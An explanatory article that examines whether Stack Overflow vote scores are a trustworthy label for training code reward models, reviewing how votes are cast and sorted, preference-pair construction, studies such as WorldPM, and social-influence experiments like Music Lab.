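# Are Stack Overflow votes a reliable quality signal for training code models?

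## How Stack Overflow votes are cast and turned into training labels

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers post questions about their code and other programmers answer them. It opened in 2008 and belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that run on the same software. Registered users can vote an answer up or down. The page shows each answer's score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and puts the highest-scoring answer first by default.

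People who build code assistants need examples of better and worse answers to the same question, and Stack Overflow has millions of questions whose answers already have vote scores. Several datasets therefore treat the answer with more votes as the better one. This is reasonable if votes pool the independent judgement of many competent readers, but less so if an answer leads because it was posted first and has stayed at the top since, or if voters reward an explanation that reads well without running the code. Knowing who votes and what they look at when they vote helps to tell which is the case.

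### Who votes, and what they see

Stack Overflow users earn reputation points mainly when other people vote for their posts. A new account starts with one point, and users have historically needed 15 to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025). A table of privileges on Meta Stack Exchange, where staff and users discuss the network's rules, lists the same thresholds for public sites, but new sites in private beta require only one point for either kind of vote. In autumn 2025, the company relaxed the rule on Stack Overflow by introducing "free votes", which newcomers can use before they reach the thresholds.

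A user who downvotes an answer also loses one point of reputation, both on the public site and under the published rules for Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's product for use inside companies. This penalty and the higher reputation threshold for downvoting both push scores upwards, since readers need more reputation to record a fault than to record approval, and lose some when they do. Someone without an account who arrives from a search engine, copies a snippet and finds that it fails does not affect the score.

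Stack Overflow has described the purpose of voting in two slightly different ways. Its help pages for Stack Internal promise that through voting "incorrect content falls to the bottom", while its 2025 announcement of free votes says only that a vote helps to indicate what "the community values". The community can value an answer that is wrong, and much of the disagreement over vote labels comes from this difference between value and correctness.

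The person who asked the question can also accept one answer, which then gets a green check mark. Acceptance does not affect the answer's score. It is a single opinion, but it comes from the only person certain to have had the problem, who also had a reason to try the code. Stack Exchange users disagree about how far to trust it. Some point out that other voters, who do not have the problem, often upvote whatever looks convincing, and others reply that askers accept answers for any reason or none. The accepted answer is not always the highest-scoring one. Stack Overflow awards a Populist badge to the author of a question's highest-scoring answer when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scored above 10. According to Stack Overflow (2026), 21 people earned the badge in February 2026, some for an alternative approach and some for replacing an outdated solution.

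Readers see a lot besides the code when they vote. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) includes an annotated page from the network's English-language site that shows what surrounds each answer. The score so far is at the top left, and the author's reputation and badges (gold, silver and bronze awards for particular achievements) are at the bottom right. The answers run down the page in a single column, so one of them has to come first.

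### How the site orders the answers

Until September 2021, Stack Overflow normally pinned the accepted answer to the top, whatever its score, and sorted the others by votes. Users had asked the company to end this pinning almost every year since 2013. In July 2021, Stack Overflow's roadmap post *The Loop* (2021) announced an experiment comparing pinning with a plain sort by score, as part of a project on outdated answers. On 8 September 2021, staff wrote on Meta Stack Exchange that Stack Overflow no longer pinned the accepted answer and now sorted strictly by score.

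Staff asked each sister site's community what it wanted, met resistance from some, and left pinning in place except where a site requested its removal. Mathematics, Physics, Ask Ubuntu and Unix & Linux dropped it. Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept it, and Academia's users split evenly. Data merged from across the network therefore mixes scores that accumulated under different display rules.

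The 2021 roadmap also suggested a "Trending" sort, which gives recent votes more weight, so a newer answer that is gaining votes quickly can appear above an older one with a larger total. In February 2022, when staff were turning the sort menu into a dropdown list, they wrote on Meta Stack Exchange that they planned to introduce Trending "in the near future". A staff comment of 8 February in the site's *Timeline for Changes to answer sorting menu* put "Highest score" first in the list. Trending later joined the menu as an option, but highest score remained the default. The site remembers when someone picks a different order, so the default applies only to people who haven't. Trending changes only the order of answers on the page. The stored score, which dataset builders download, still gives old and recent votes equal weight.

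### How a lead feeds itself

Suppose that two programmers write equally good answers to the same question, one after ten minutes and the other after three hours. Until the late answer appears, readers find only the early one, and a few of them vote for it. The late answer starts with a score of zero, so it goes underneath. The next readers start at the top, find that the early answer works, vote for it and leave, many of them without scrolling further. Their votes keep it in first place, where the next readers also see it first. Under the old rule, the asker could also pin the early answer to the top by accepting it before the late one existed.

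This process is called cumulative advantage, in which something becomes more popular because it is already popular. Every voter in the example judged correctly that the early answer works, but the vote total doesn't measure whether it is better than the late one.

Dev and colleagues distinguish three biases that can drive cumulative advantage, which grows over time. They define each bias by imagining two otherwise identical posts. Position bias is present if the post higher in the list receives more upvotes, as one would expect when readers give most of their attention to the top. Social influence is present if the post with the higher score so far receives more upvotes because voters are influenced by earlier votes. Reputation bias is present if the post by the author with the higher reputation receives more upvotes.

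Reputation bias also gives an author who earns upvotes on one question an advantage on others, because those upvotes add to the reputation score shown under everything the author posts.

The usual defence of vote totals is the wisdom of crowds, the principle that the average of many judgements tends towards the true value. Dev and colleagues note that this principle assumes people judge independently and vary in ability. Visible scores, ranked lists and badges all work against independence. The size of this effect is hard to measure from the site's own records because answers are sorted by score, so position and score nearly always change together. An answer may have gained votes at the top because of its position, its visible score or its quality.

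### From a score to a preference pair

Take a question with three answers: A with a score of 42, B with 7 and C with 1. A dataset builder who trusts the votes turns them into preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same question with one labelled better than the other:

- A is better than B (42 against 7)
- A is better than C (42 against 1)
- B is better than C (7 against 1)

A question whose n answers all have different scores yields n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so ten answers give 45. Two answers with equal scores don't form a pair.

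This step discards much of what the page recorded. Unless the builder weights the pairs, the 35-vote gap between A and B and the 6-vote gap between B and C become the same kind of label. The pair doesn't show whether A's score of 42 came from 42 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 60 upvotes and 18 downvotes by people who found a bug. The pair also omits when each answer was posted and how many people scrolled down to C.

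To train a model on such pairs, developers commonly use a formula that carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The model gives each answer a number, its reward r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that the one answer is preferred to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

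Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If the model assigns rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, then A is preferred to B with probability 0.88, B to C with probability 0.73, and A to C with probability 0.95. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change them.

Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the answers labelled better. The usual penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner. The penalty is 0.69 when the two answers have equal rewards, 0.13 when the labelled winner's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. The penalty is therefore largest where the model's ranking contradicts the label. For a given gap in rewards, it is the same whether the model or the votes are wrong.

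The Bradley-Terry formula describes paired comparisons, in which a judge considers two items and picks one. Stack Overflow voters rarely do that. Instead, two partly overlapping groups of people vote on answers A and B, and the dataset builder later infers that the crowd prefers A. If far more readers saw A than B, the votes don't compare the two answers on equal terms.

Developers use the pairs to train two kinds of model. A ranker, trained with learning-to-rank methods, orders candidate answers so that a search tool or code assistant can show the best one first. A reward model scores each answer, and developers use the scores to choose among another model's outputs or to train that model to produce higher-scoring ones.

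### A site that now gathers few new votes

The number of new Stack Overflow questions has fallen below 1,000 a month, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026). The monthly counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's data.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
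| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The September 2026 figure is less than half of one per cent of the peak. The true fall is probably steeper, because the counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones. The count for a given month also depends on when the query is run. For July 2026, it was 1,442 in one report and 1,175 by late October. Neither effect alters the downward trend. AI cannot account for all of the decline, because the monthly number had already dropped by almost half when ChatGPT appeared.

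The company rejects the conclusion that many people draw from the chart. On 29 October 2026 its senior vice-president of community published a reply, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. The senior vice-president conceded that 64% of respondents to the company's 2026 developer survey visit less often for simple questions, but argued that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge. According to the reply, Stack Overflow's "human-validated content is used to train and improve models", and developers still get answers that began on the site through an assistant in their code editor. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) found many developers who regard the site as an archive, while the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the magazine that "Stack is far from dead".

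For training labels, the two descriptions are compatible, because the content is in use but most of it is old. People can still vote on a ten-year-old answer, but few new questions arrive to produce new sets of competing answers. Votes on those new questions may also mean something different. Since 19 February 2026, Stack Overflow has let all users ask open-ended questions, which invite recommendations and personal experience, and an upvote on a recommendation can mean only that the voter has the same preference. Preference pairs built from the site today come overwhelmingly from questions asked before 2023, most of them from the years when the accepted answer appeared at the top of the page regardless of its score.

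## The case for training on votes

A reward model for code needs thousands of judgements about which of two answers is better, made by people who can program. Hugging Face's tutorial *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes collecting such ratings throughout training as "expensive and slow". It instead infers which answers users preferred from Stack Exchange scores, which are based on votes that users have already cast without pay.

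The supply of voted-on answers is also very large. Hugging Face's public dataset *StackExchange Paired* holds more than ten million answer pairs, even with a limit of ten per question. Stack Overflow markets its archive to AI developers as more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators".

Voters tend to know the subject, too. Upvoting requires a minimum reputation, so a voter has usually written something on the site that other users approved of. Many voters came to the page because they had the same problem as the person asking, which is rarely true of hired annotators.

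Finally, each pair compares two answers to the same question, which matters because a raw vote count depends heavily on how many people have the problem. An ordinary answer about undoing a change in Git, the version-control tool most programmers use, can easily outscore a brilliant one about a rare compiler error. Comparing answers to the same question removes most of that difference, since they share a page and much of their audience. It doesn't correct for how long each answer has been on the page.

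### A benchmark that ranks answers by popularity

In *Can Machines Read Coding Manuals Yet?*, Abdelaziz, Dolby and colleagues (2021) built five tests of how well language models understand text about code. In one of them, forum answer ranking, the model has to order the answers to a question by popularity. The test uses 500,000 questions with at least three answers each and 4.9 on average. The team gave the most popular answer to each question a target of 1, the least popular 0 and the rest values in between. When answers tied, the team kept only one.

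One argument for the quality of vote-based labels is that they are "crowd annotated by humans, which is how most gold standards get ...". The comparison is fair in terms of the number of people involved, but annotators in most projects, unlike Stack Overflow voters, don't see a running total before they decide.

The benchmark's main measure is mean reciprocal rank, which averages a model's scores over all questions. A model scores 1 on a question if it ranks the most popular answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Models with no training on the task scored between 0.59 and 0.61. The best model, which Abdelaziz and colleagues had trained on all five tasks together, scored 0.69. Shuffling the answers at random would score 0.61 on average for a question with three answers and 0.46 for one with five, so even the best model does not reliably rank the most popular answer first. Still,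 the improvement with training means that popular answers share features that a model can find in their text.

### Votes as preparation for better labels

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used votes for a more limited purpose. They expected to fine-tune their reward models on small sets of careful human comparisons, and they added an earlier stage of training on votes, which they called preference model pre-training. Under this plan, a model only has to learn roughly what people like in an answer from the votes, and fine-tuning on the careful comparisons can correct it afterwards.

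They first turned each answer's votes into a score:

- score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number
- plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer
- −1 if the net vote is negative

An answer with 3 upvotes scores log₂(3 + 1) = 2, and one with 60 scores log₂(60 + 1) ≈ 5.93, which rounds to 6. The two answers differ by 57 votes but only 4 points, or 3 if the asker accepted the answer with fewer votes. Acceptance adds one point, about as much as doubling an answer's upvotes, so an accepted answer with 30 upvotes scores the same as an unaccepted one with 60.

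From each question, the team sampled two answers with different scores, skipping questions whose answers all had the same score. Every total from 45 to 89 upvotes rounds to 6, so answers with 60 and 80 upvotes cannot form a pair, but answers with 0 and 1 can. The logarithm therefore removes some pairs of popular answers with similar totals, and it keeps an answer with 60 upvotes from scoring sixty times as high as an answer with one. But apart from the bonus for acceptance, the scoring never reverses the order of two answers, so a late answer with 3 upvotes still ranks below an early one with 60.

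This procedure yielded 5.8 million training pairs. The team added 1.1 million pairs from Reddit comments and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism, so Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on other tasks. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, models above roughly one billion parameters were clearly more accurate if they had first trained on the mixture. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs, and small models gained little or nothing. For large models, votes had replaced some of the more expensive labels, which researchers call a gain in sample efficiency.

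The gain depended on how Askell and colleagues used the votes. When they trained only on which answer had won, the extra stage usually made the model worse than skipping it. It helped once they also trained the model to imitate the winning answer. They suspect that comparisons alone teach trivial features such as length. They also improved results by discarding part of the ranking. Splitting each pair into two separate judgements, one that the winner is good and one that the loser is bad, raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They attribute this to a detailed ranking learned from a forum interfering when the next task requires a different ranking.

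None of these fine-tuning tasks involved code. The models chose between summaries, picked sensible endings for descriptions of events and answered questions about ethics. The paper also includes an experiment on code correctness, but its labels came from running programs against tests, not from votes.

### Using votes to train programming assistants

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain*, applied nearly the same formula to Stack Overflow questions about Python. They used it to train a reward model that compared two answers and matched 95% of the labels in their validation data. A second version, which predicted a number for each answer, reached 93%.

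These figures support votes less strongly than they seem to, because most of the comparisons did not involve two human answers. After filtering, the comparison set had 1,804 rows of real answers. The researchers added 6,872 answers written by their own small language model, most of them uninformative or wrong, and labelled these as worse. A reward model can do well on such data by distinguishing human writing from a weak model's. The researchers also removed every post that contained a block of code, because they knew of no established way to grade generated code, so the data covers only programming advice in prose.

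They tried to adjust for the age and popularity of questions by dividing each answer's votes by the number of answers to the question. This doesn't change how answers to the same question rank, because they all have the same divisor.

Yang, He and colleagues (2024) made a bolder case for votes in *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering*, writing that "high-quality text is usually accompanied by a high number of votes". They add that votes tend to favour general solutions, which is useful in software because similar problems come up in different places. Their system, ALMupQA, starts from a seven-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's model for programming, and learns from Python questions whose answers contain code.

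ALMupQA ranks the answers to a question by a weighted sum of three scores. One comes from a language model's assessment of the text, and one from how an answer's votes compare with those of the accepted answer. The vote score itself rescales the totals within a question:

vote score = (v − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For answers A, B and C in the earlier example, with 42, 7 and 1 votes, this gives labels of 1, 0.15 and 0. Unlike simple preference pairs, these labels show that B is much closer in votes to C than to A. Any inflation in A's total also distorts the labels.

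Yang and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure what each contributed. Without the vote score, a measure of similarity between the model's code and the reference code fell from 63.53 to 49.87. The lower figure is probably a mistake, so the large drop is not good evidence for votes. Three of the six results for this version match, to two decimal places, the results that the paper gives elsewhere for GPT-NeoX, an unrelated model. The drop is also larger than the one from removing the entire ranking stage, which includes the vote score. The three results that don't match GPT-NeoX's fell by between 0.1 and 2.3 points.

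The team also asked GPT-4 to score answers out of ten. ALMupQA averaged 7.54, against 7.51 for GPT-3.5 and 7.43 for the original Code Llama. They did not run any of the generated code.

### The circularity objection

Many of these results share the weakness that they evaluate models against votes. Hugging Face trained its reward model on 100,000 pairs and evaluated it on 50,000 others, using votes to label both sets. The forum-ranking benchmark likewise grades models by how well they predict unseen votes.

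If people who answer within minutes tend to write briefly, and answering early wins votes, a reward model trained on those votes would learn to score brief answers higher. This would raise its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same site, where brief answers also won for the same reason. The model's scores would partly reflect the advantage of answering early, even though its input doesn't include posting times, because brevity correlates with answering early.

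High accuracy on held-out votes shows that the votes are not purely random. It cannot reveal a consistent bias, because the held-out votes share it, and adding more of them would not help. Testing whether votes teach a model to recognise correct code requires labels from another source, such as running the code.

### Fifteen million pairs and a test that does not use votes

The best reply to the objection comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. The researchers trained models on votes at a much larger scale and then tested them on questions with checkable answers.

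To form pairs, they randomly picked two answers with different net votes from each question and labelled the one with more votes as better. They counted acceptance as one additional upvote and did not use a logarithm.

Before choosing a source, they trained a model with seven billion parameters on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the model chose the better response. Random guessing would score 50%.

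| Source of votes | Checkable answers | Human preferences | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.1 | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Reddit | 59.4 | 55.1 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 57.7 | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

The first column averages scores on five sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The second uses people's choices between chatbot responses, and the last two are general tests for reward models. Stack Exchange came first on every measure. Training on Stack Overflow alone gave 63.0% on checkable answers, about the same as training on the whole network or on the mathematics site alone. Votes on Stack Exchange evidently carry more useful information than votes elsewhere, and this information is not specific to one subject.

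Wang and colleagues then gathered as many Stack Exchange pairs as they could, about 15 million, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the Bradley-Terry penalty on each test set during training. A falling penalty means the model is getting better at identifying the right response.

Two of the test sets consist of code. MBPP-Plus contains short Python exercises, each with one response that solves the problem and one that fails. The team also compared correct and incorrect responses on HumanEvalPack, a harder set of programming problems.

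| Model size | MBPP-Plus | HumanEvalPack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | no improvement with more votes | no improvement |
| 7 billion | weak improvement | penalty rose |
| 72 billion | steady improvement | steady improvement |

Learning from votes made the largest model better at recognising code that works, even though nobody had checked the votes against a test. This suggests that popularity is related to correctness. The results for the smaller models are less encouraging. On HumanEvalPack, training on more votes increased the middle-sized model's penalty. The penalty is heaviest for confident mistakes, so it can rise even if the model doesn't make more mistakes, but the votes clearly didn't help that model on this benchmark.

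The researchers removed Claude 3 Haiku's responses from the MBPP-Plus data after tracing erratic scores to them. Haiku's correct programs were usually shorter than its incorrect ones, so length could stand in for correctness. That is a sensible reason, but the removal also took out cases that would have counted against a reward model that favours long answers.

### What votes add to careful labels

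The team also repeated the Askell experiment with code among the tests. They fine-tuned reward models on three existing preference datasets, with and without the vote stage first. These are the accuracies of the 72-billion-parameter model on code, after an adjustment for length and formatting:

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP-Plus, without votes | MBPP-Plus, with votes | RM-Bench code, without votes | RM-Bench code, with votes |
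|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 70.5 | 78.8 | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 75.0 | 79.5 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 82.3 | 82.4 | 72.2 | 73.5 |

Adding votes raised scores by more than eight points on both tests when other data was scarce, but barely raised the MBPP-Plus score when other data was plentiful. The largest fine-tuning set produced the best results in the table, with or without votes. The seven-billion-parameter model improved by one to four points on both code tests with all three datasets, although it had scored poorly on HumanEvalPack before fine-tuning.

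For developers with a small annotation budget, this is the most practical argument for using votes. It is a stronger reason to use them as a first stage than as the only labels.

### Does a bigger lead make a better label?

A one-vote lead could easily be an accident, so dataset builders might expect pairs with wider score gaps to work better. Wang and colleagues grouped their pairs by score gap and trained a separate model on each group.

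| Difference in score | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 59.4 | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| 3–5 | 59.5 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
| 6–10 | 59.3 | 85.5 | 73.2 |
| 11 or more | 60.5 | 85.2 | 71.1 |

They conclude that the size of the gap does not affect performance. This slightly simplifies the results, since wider gaps helped on RewardBench and hurt on RM-Bench, but they made almost no difference on checkable answers.

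If every vote were an independent judgement, a lead of eleven votes would be much better evidence of quality than a lead of one, and the answer pairs with wide gaps should have produced the better model. Cumulative advantage would explain why they did not, because votes an answer gains by already being ahead add little information about its quality.

A more benign explanation is that the labels with narrow gaps may already be right most of the time, and a model that trains on many pairs can average out many wrong ones. The groups also contain different questions, because only pages with many readers produce gaps of eleven or more. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, but it shows that keeping only the wide gaps is a poor way to clean vote labels. It leaves open whether the leading answer deserved its lead, since an answer with a head start may be ahead by one vote or by a hundred.

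### The votes that point the wrong way

Wang and colleagues initially believed that forum votes were very noisy, so they scored both answers in each pair with an existing reward model and dropped the pairs where its ranking differed from the voters'. This raised accuracy on checkable answers from 57.7% to 62.9% on Quora, but only from 62.1% to 64.1% on Stack Exchange, which suggests that Stack Exchange votes were cleaner to begin with.

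They then trained models on the rejected pairs alone, using the voters' labels. On checkable questions, these models chose the right response only 35 or 36% of the time. Random labels would have produced a result close to 50%, so the votes in these pairs had systematically trained the models to prefer the wrong response.

The researchers interpret such contradictions as genuine human preferences that a model should learn to reconcile, and they advise against treating them as noise. This is reasonable for matters of taste, such as whether an explanation should be long or a single line. It is less convincing for questions that have a right answer, where a preference that leads a model to choose wrong responses is an error for anyone building a code assistant. In the full dataset, pairs that favor the right answer outweigh those that favor a wrong one.

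Scale did help with one known shortcut, favouring longer answers. These tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, and the models learned this quickly. Early in training, one model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had more votes but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one did. With more data, its accuracy on the second group kept rising while its accuracy on the first stayed about level. Supporters of training on votes can fairly say that a large enough model, given enough pairs, learns to rely less on a superficial pattern it picked up at first.

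### How far the reply reaches

The tests on code answer the broad form of the circularity objection by showing that votes agree with correctness often enough for a large model to learn from them. They don't establish how often votes and correctness disagree, because a dataset can improve a model even when a sizeable minority of its labels are wrong.

The tests also do not isolate the effect of posting early. The appendices to *WorldPM* cover score gaps, topics, batch sizes, learning rates, answer length and several kinds of filtering, but they do not control for the age of an answer or the order of posting. A pair may compare an answer that had ten years to collect votes with one that had ten days. To measure how much this affects the model, researchers would have to train a second model on the same number of pairs, with answers of similar age in each pair, and compare the two models on code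 that can be run.

The tests are also narrower than the site. They are short Python exercises with exact specifications, and their answers stay correct for years. Stack Overflow questions are often about a particular library, error message or configuration file, and an answer that was right in 2014 can fail after an update. The 15 million pairs came from the whole Stack Exchange network, so the gains on code cannot all be credited to programmers' votes.

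Wang and colleagues themselves do not recommend votes as the main way to judge code. They note that developers can now use accurate rules to reward correct programs directly, and they expect reward models to matter most where nobody can write such rules.

Recent work on code puts more weight on clean labels. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model whose training data counted only solutions that passed every test as good outperformed one that also counted solutions passing more than 70% of the tests. The researchers attribute the difference to faulty programs among the examples labeled good. *Themis* (2026), a family of reward models for eight programming languages, uses 350,000 code preferences drawn from recorded changes to software, programming contests and model outputs. Before training on the main set of code comparisons, it still has a stage like the one Askell and colleagues proposed,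 with more than 110,000 general preferences from existing datasets.

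## The case that popularity records early visibility

An answer that leads another by 42 votes to 7 might have lost if the other author had posted first. Nobody can check, because each Stack Overflow page has only one history. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving several groups of people the same list of items, starting every count at zero, and hiding each group's choices from the other groups. The groups should end up with similar rankings if popularity follows quality, and different rankings if it follows early luck.

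### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, chose from 48 songs by bands they had almost certainly never heard of. They clicked on a song to play it, then rated it from one to five stars, and only after that could they download it for free.

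The site assigned newcomers at random. One in five entered an independent condition, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

A song's share of downloads in the independent condition served as the measure of its quality, meaning its appeal to these listeners rather than to critics. People in this condition didn't know what anyone else had chosen, and each saw the songs in a different random order, so no song could benefit from an early lead or a good place on the page.

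Salganik and colleagues then compared the worlds with the independent condition on two measures. The first, inequality, describes how unevenly a world divides its downloads. If song i has a share mᵢ of all downloads and there are S songs, the Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share and close to 1 when one song out of many has the entire share. Three songs with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give a coefficient of 0.33.

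The second measure, unpredictability, follows one song across the worlds:

uᵢ = the average of |mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

A song with 2%, 5% and 11% of the downloads in three worlds has an unpredictability of 6 percentage points, the average difference between pairs of worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, and the overall figure is the average across all 48 songs. Some variation would appear even if participants didn't influence each other, because each group contains different people. To measure this, the researchers randomly split the independent participants into two halves, compared them, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

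### A random grid and a sorted list

In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a grid, in a different random order. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Position could not have caused either difference, so the visible download counts must have caused both.

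In the second experiment, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column of songs, with the most downloaded at the top and each song's download count beside its title. Inequality and unpredictability both rose further. This layout resembles a Stack Overflow page much more than the random grid does.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each. The researchers ran the grid and list experiments one after the other and recruited from different parts of the same website, rather than assigning people to a layout at random. Women made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, later repeated the sorted-list version with 2,930 people, most of them older, and got similar results, so the effects are less likely to be specific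 to one kind of audience.

Quality still mattered in both experiments. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

Someone who built preference pairs from one of these worlds would usually get the right label when a pair set one of the best songs against one of the worst. But a pair of middling songs could easily get opposite labels in two worlds, and the download counts from a single world would not show which labels were unstable.

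### How honest judges can widen a lead

Music Lab participants heard each song before deciding, so they were not simply endorsing whatever was popular. A model fitted to the Music Lab data explains how a lead can grow anyway. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, present it in two stages: a person first picks something to try and then decides whether to approve it. The probability of trying item i is

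P(try i) = vᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(aⱼ + dⱼ)

Here v is the visibility of the item's position, a is how attractive it looks before anyone opens it, and d is its number of downloads so far. After trying the item, the person downloads it with probability q, its quality. Position and popularity affect only the chance that the person tries the item.

The same model can describe two answers, using invented numbers. Answer A has 20 votes and answer B has 5. A is at the top, where it is three times as visible as B. Both look equally attractive, with a = 5. The probability that a reader tries A is 3 × 25 / (3 × 25 + 1 × 10), or 0.88. Suppose A solves the problem for 60% of readers and B for 80%, and that readers try one answer and upvote it if it works. Of the next 100 readers, about 53 will upvote A and 9 will upvote B, so the worse answer gains almost six times as many votes even though every vote is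 honest.

Work such as *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* examines whether B can ever catch up, but a dataset builder who downloads the scores while A is still ahead will label A as better.

Abeliuk and colleagues also tested the effect of list order by showing 1,621 people ten science stories and asking each person to read one and decide whether to recommend it. Some groups saw the stories ranked by popularity, with the most recommended first. Others saw them ranked by the share of their readers who recommended them, which removes the advantage of having had more readers. When both kinds of group could see recommendation levels, the results were significantly less predictable under the popularity ranking.

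The difference is partly due to the design. The team pooled data from every world to estimate quality, so all the quality-ranked worlds had the same order at any given moment, which would naturally make them agree more. Each popularity world developed its own order. Even so, the result suggests that the sorting caused much of the unpredictability. Two members of the team, Tad Hogg and Kristina Lerman, had found in earlier experiments that the order of a list could produce as much inequality and unpredictability as Music Lab had, even when people saw no counts.

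### False rankings that came true

If popularity feeds on itself, falsely presenting something as popular should be able to make it popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested this in a music market with 12,207 participants by inverting the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular and vice versa.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, so the inverted ranking did not hold across the whole market. The false information also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

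The experiment was a much harsher test than a normal Stack Overflow page, where the early leader is usually a reasonable answer written quickly, not the worst of the set. The recovery of the best songs therefore gives some reassurance that outstanding answers can recover too. It gives less reassurance about a good answer that is only somewhat better than the leader, since most songs in the experiment did not regain their places.

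### One random upvote

Unlike a download, which is a choice for private use, a vote is a public rating. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied votes on a working news site where users rate each other's comments. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen new comments a single vote, regardless of content. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an upvote, 1,942 a downvote, and 95,290 served as controls.

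The random upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 first viewers would normally upvote, about 66 would after the random vote. Comments given the random upvote finished with ratings 25% higher on average. MIT News reported that they were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

Downvotes had no such lasting effect. Comments given a random downvote attracted more downvotes, but also a larger number of upvotes from people who seem to have thought the low rating unfair, so the two reactions cancelled out. Users did not downvote comments given a random upvote any more often than the controls, according to the original paper as quoted in *Meta*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

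The site did not sort comments by popularity, so the extra upvote changed the score readers saw but not the comment's position on the page. The experiment therefore isolates social influence better than Music Lab's sorted list does. It probably also underestimates the effect on sites where a vote changes both score and position.

A vote can attract other votes by changing people's opinions or by bringing in more voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could follow the same users over time and see when they abstained. The random votes led more people to vote, but the team found little evidence that these people were more inclined to upvote. The proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the same comment differently.

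In this experiment, the researchers detected herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but none under economics, IT, fun or general news, which is a reason to doubt that the result applies to programmers. The economist Matthew Jackson, commenting for MIT News, wondered whether the difference had to do with how subjective a topic is. If so, questions about code should be among the more resistant to herding. But comments on technology news are not solutions to programming problems, and with 4,049 upvotes spread over seven topics, the researchers could have missed a modest effect in any one of them.

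### Reddit, where a vote also moves the post

Reddit is a discussion site that ranks posts partly by score, so an early vote affects both a post's visibility and its displayed score. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) wrote a program that picked a new post every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same for comments. The votes arrived after a delay of zero to sixty minutes. Four days later, the programs recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

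They collected 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. The table sets their average results beside those of the earlier experiment.

| Where the random vote went | After an upvote | After a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a site that did not rank by score (Muchnik and colleagues) | 25% higher | no lasting change |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | 11% higher | 5% lower |
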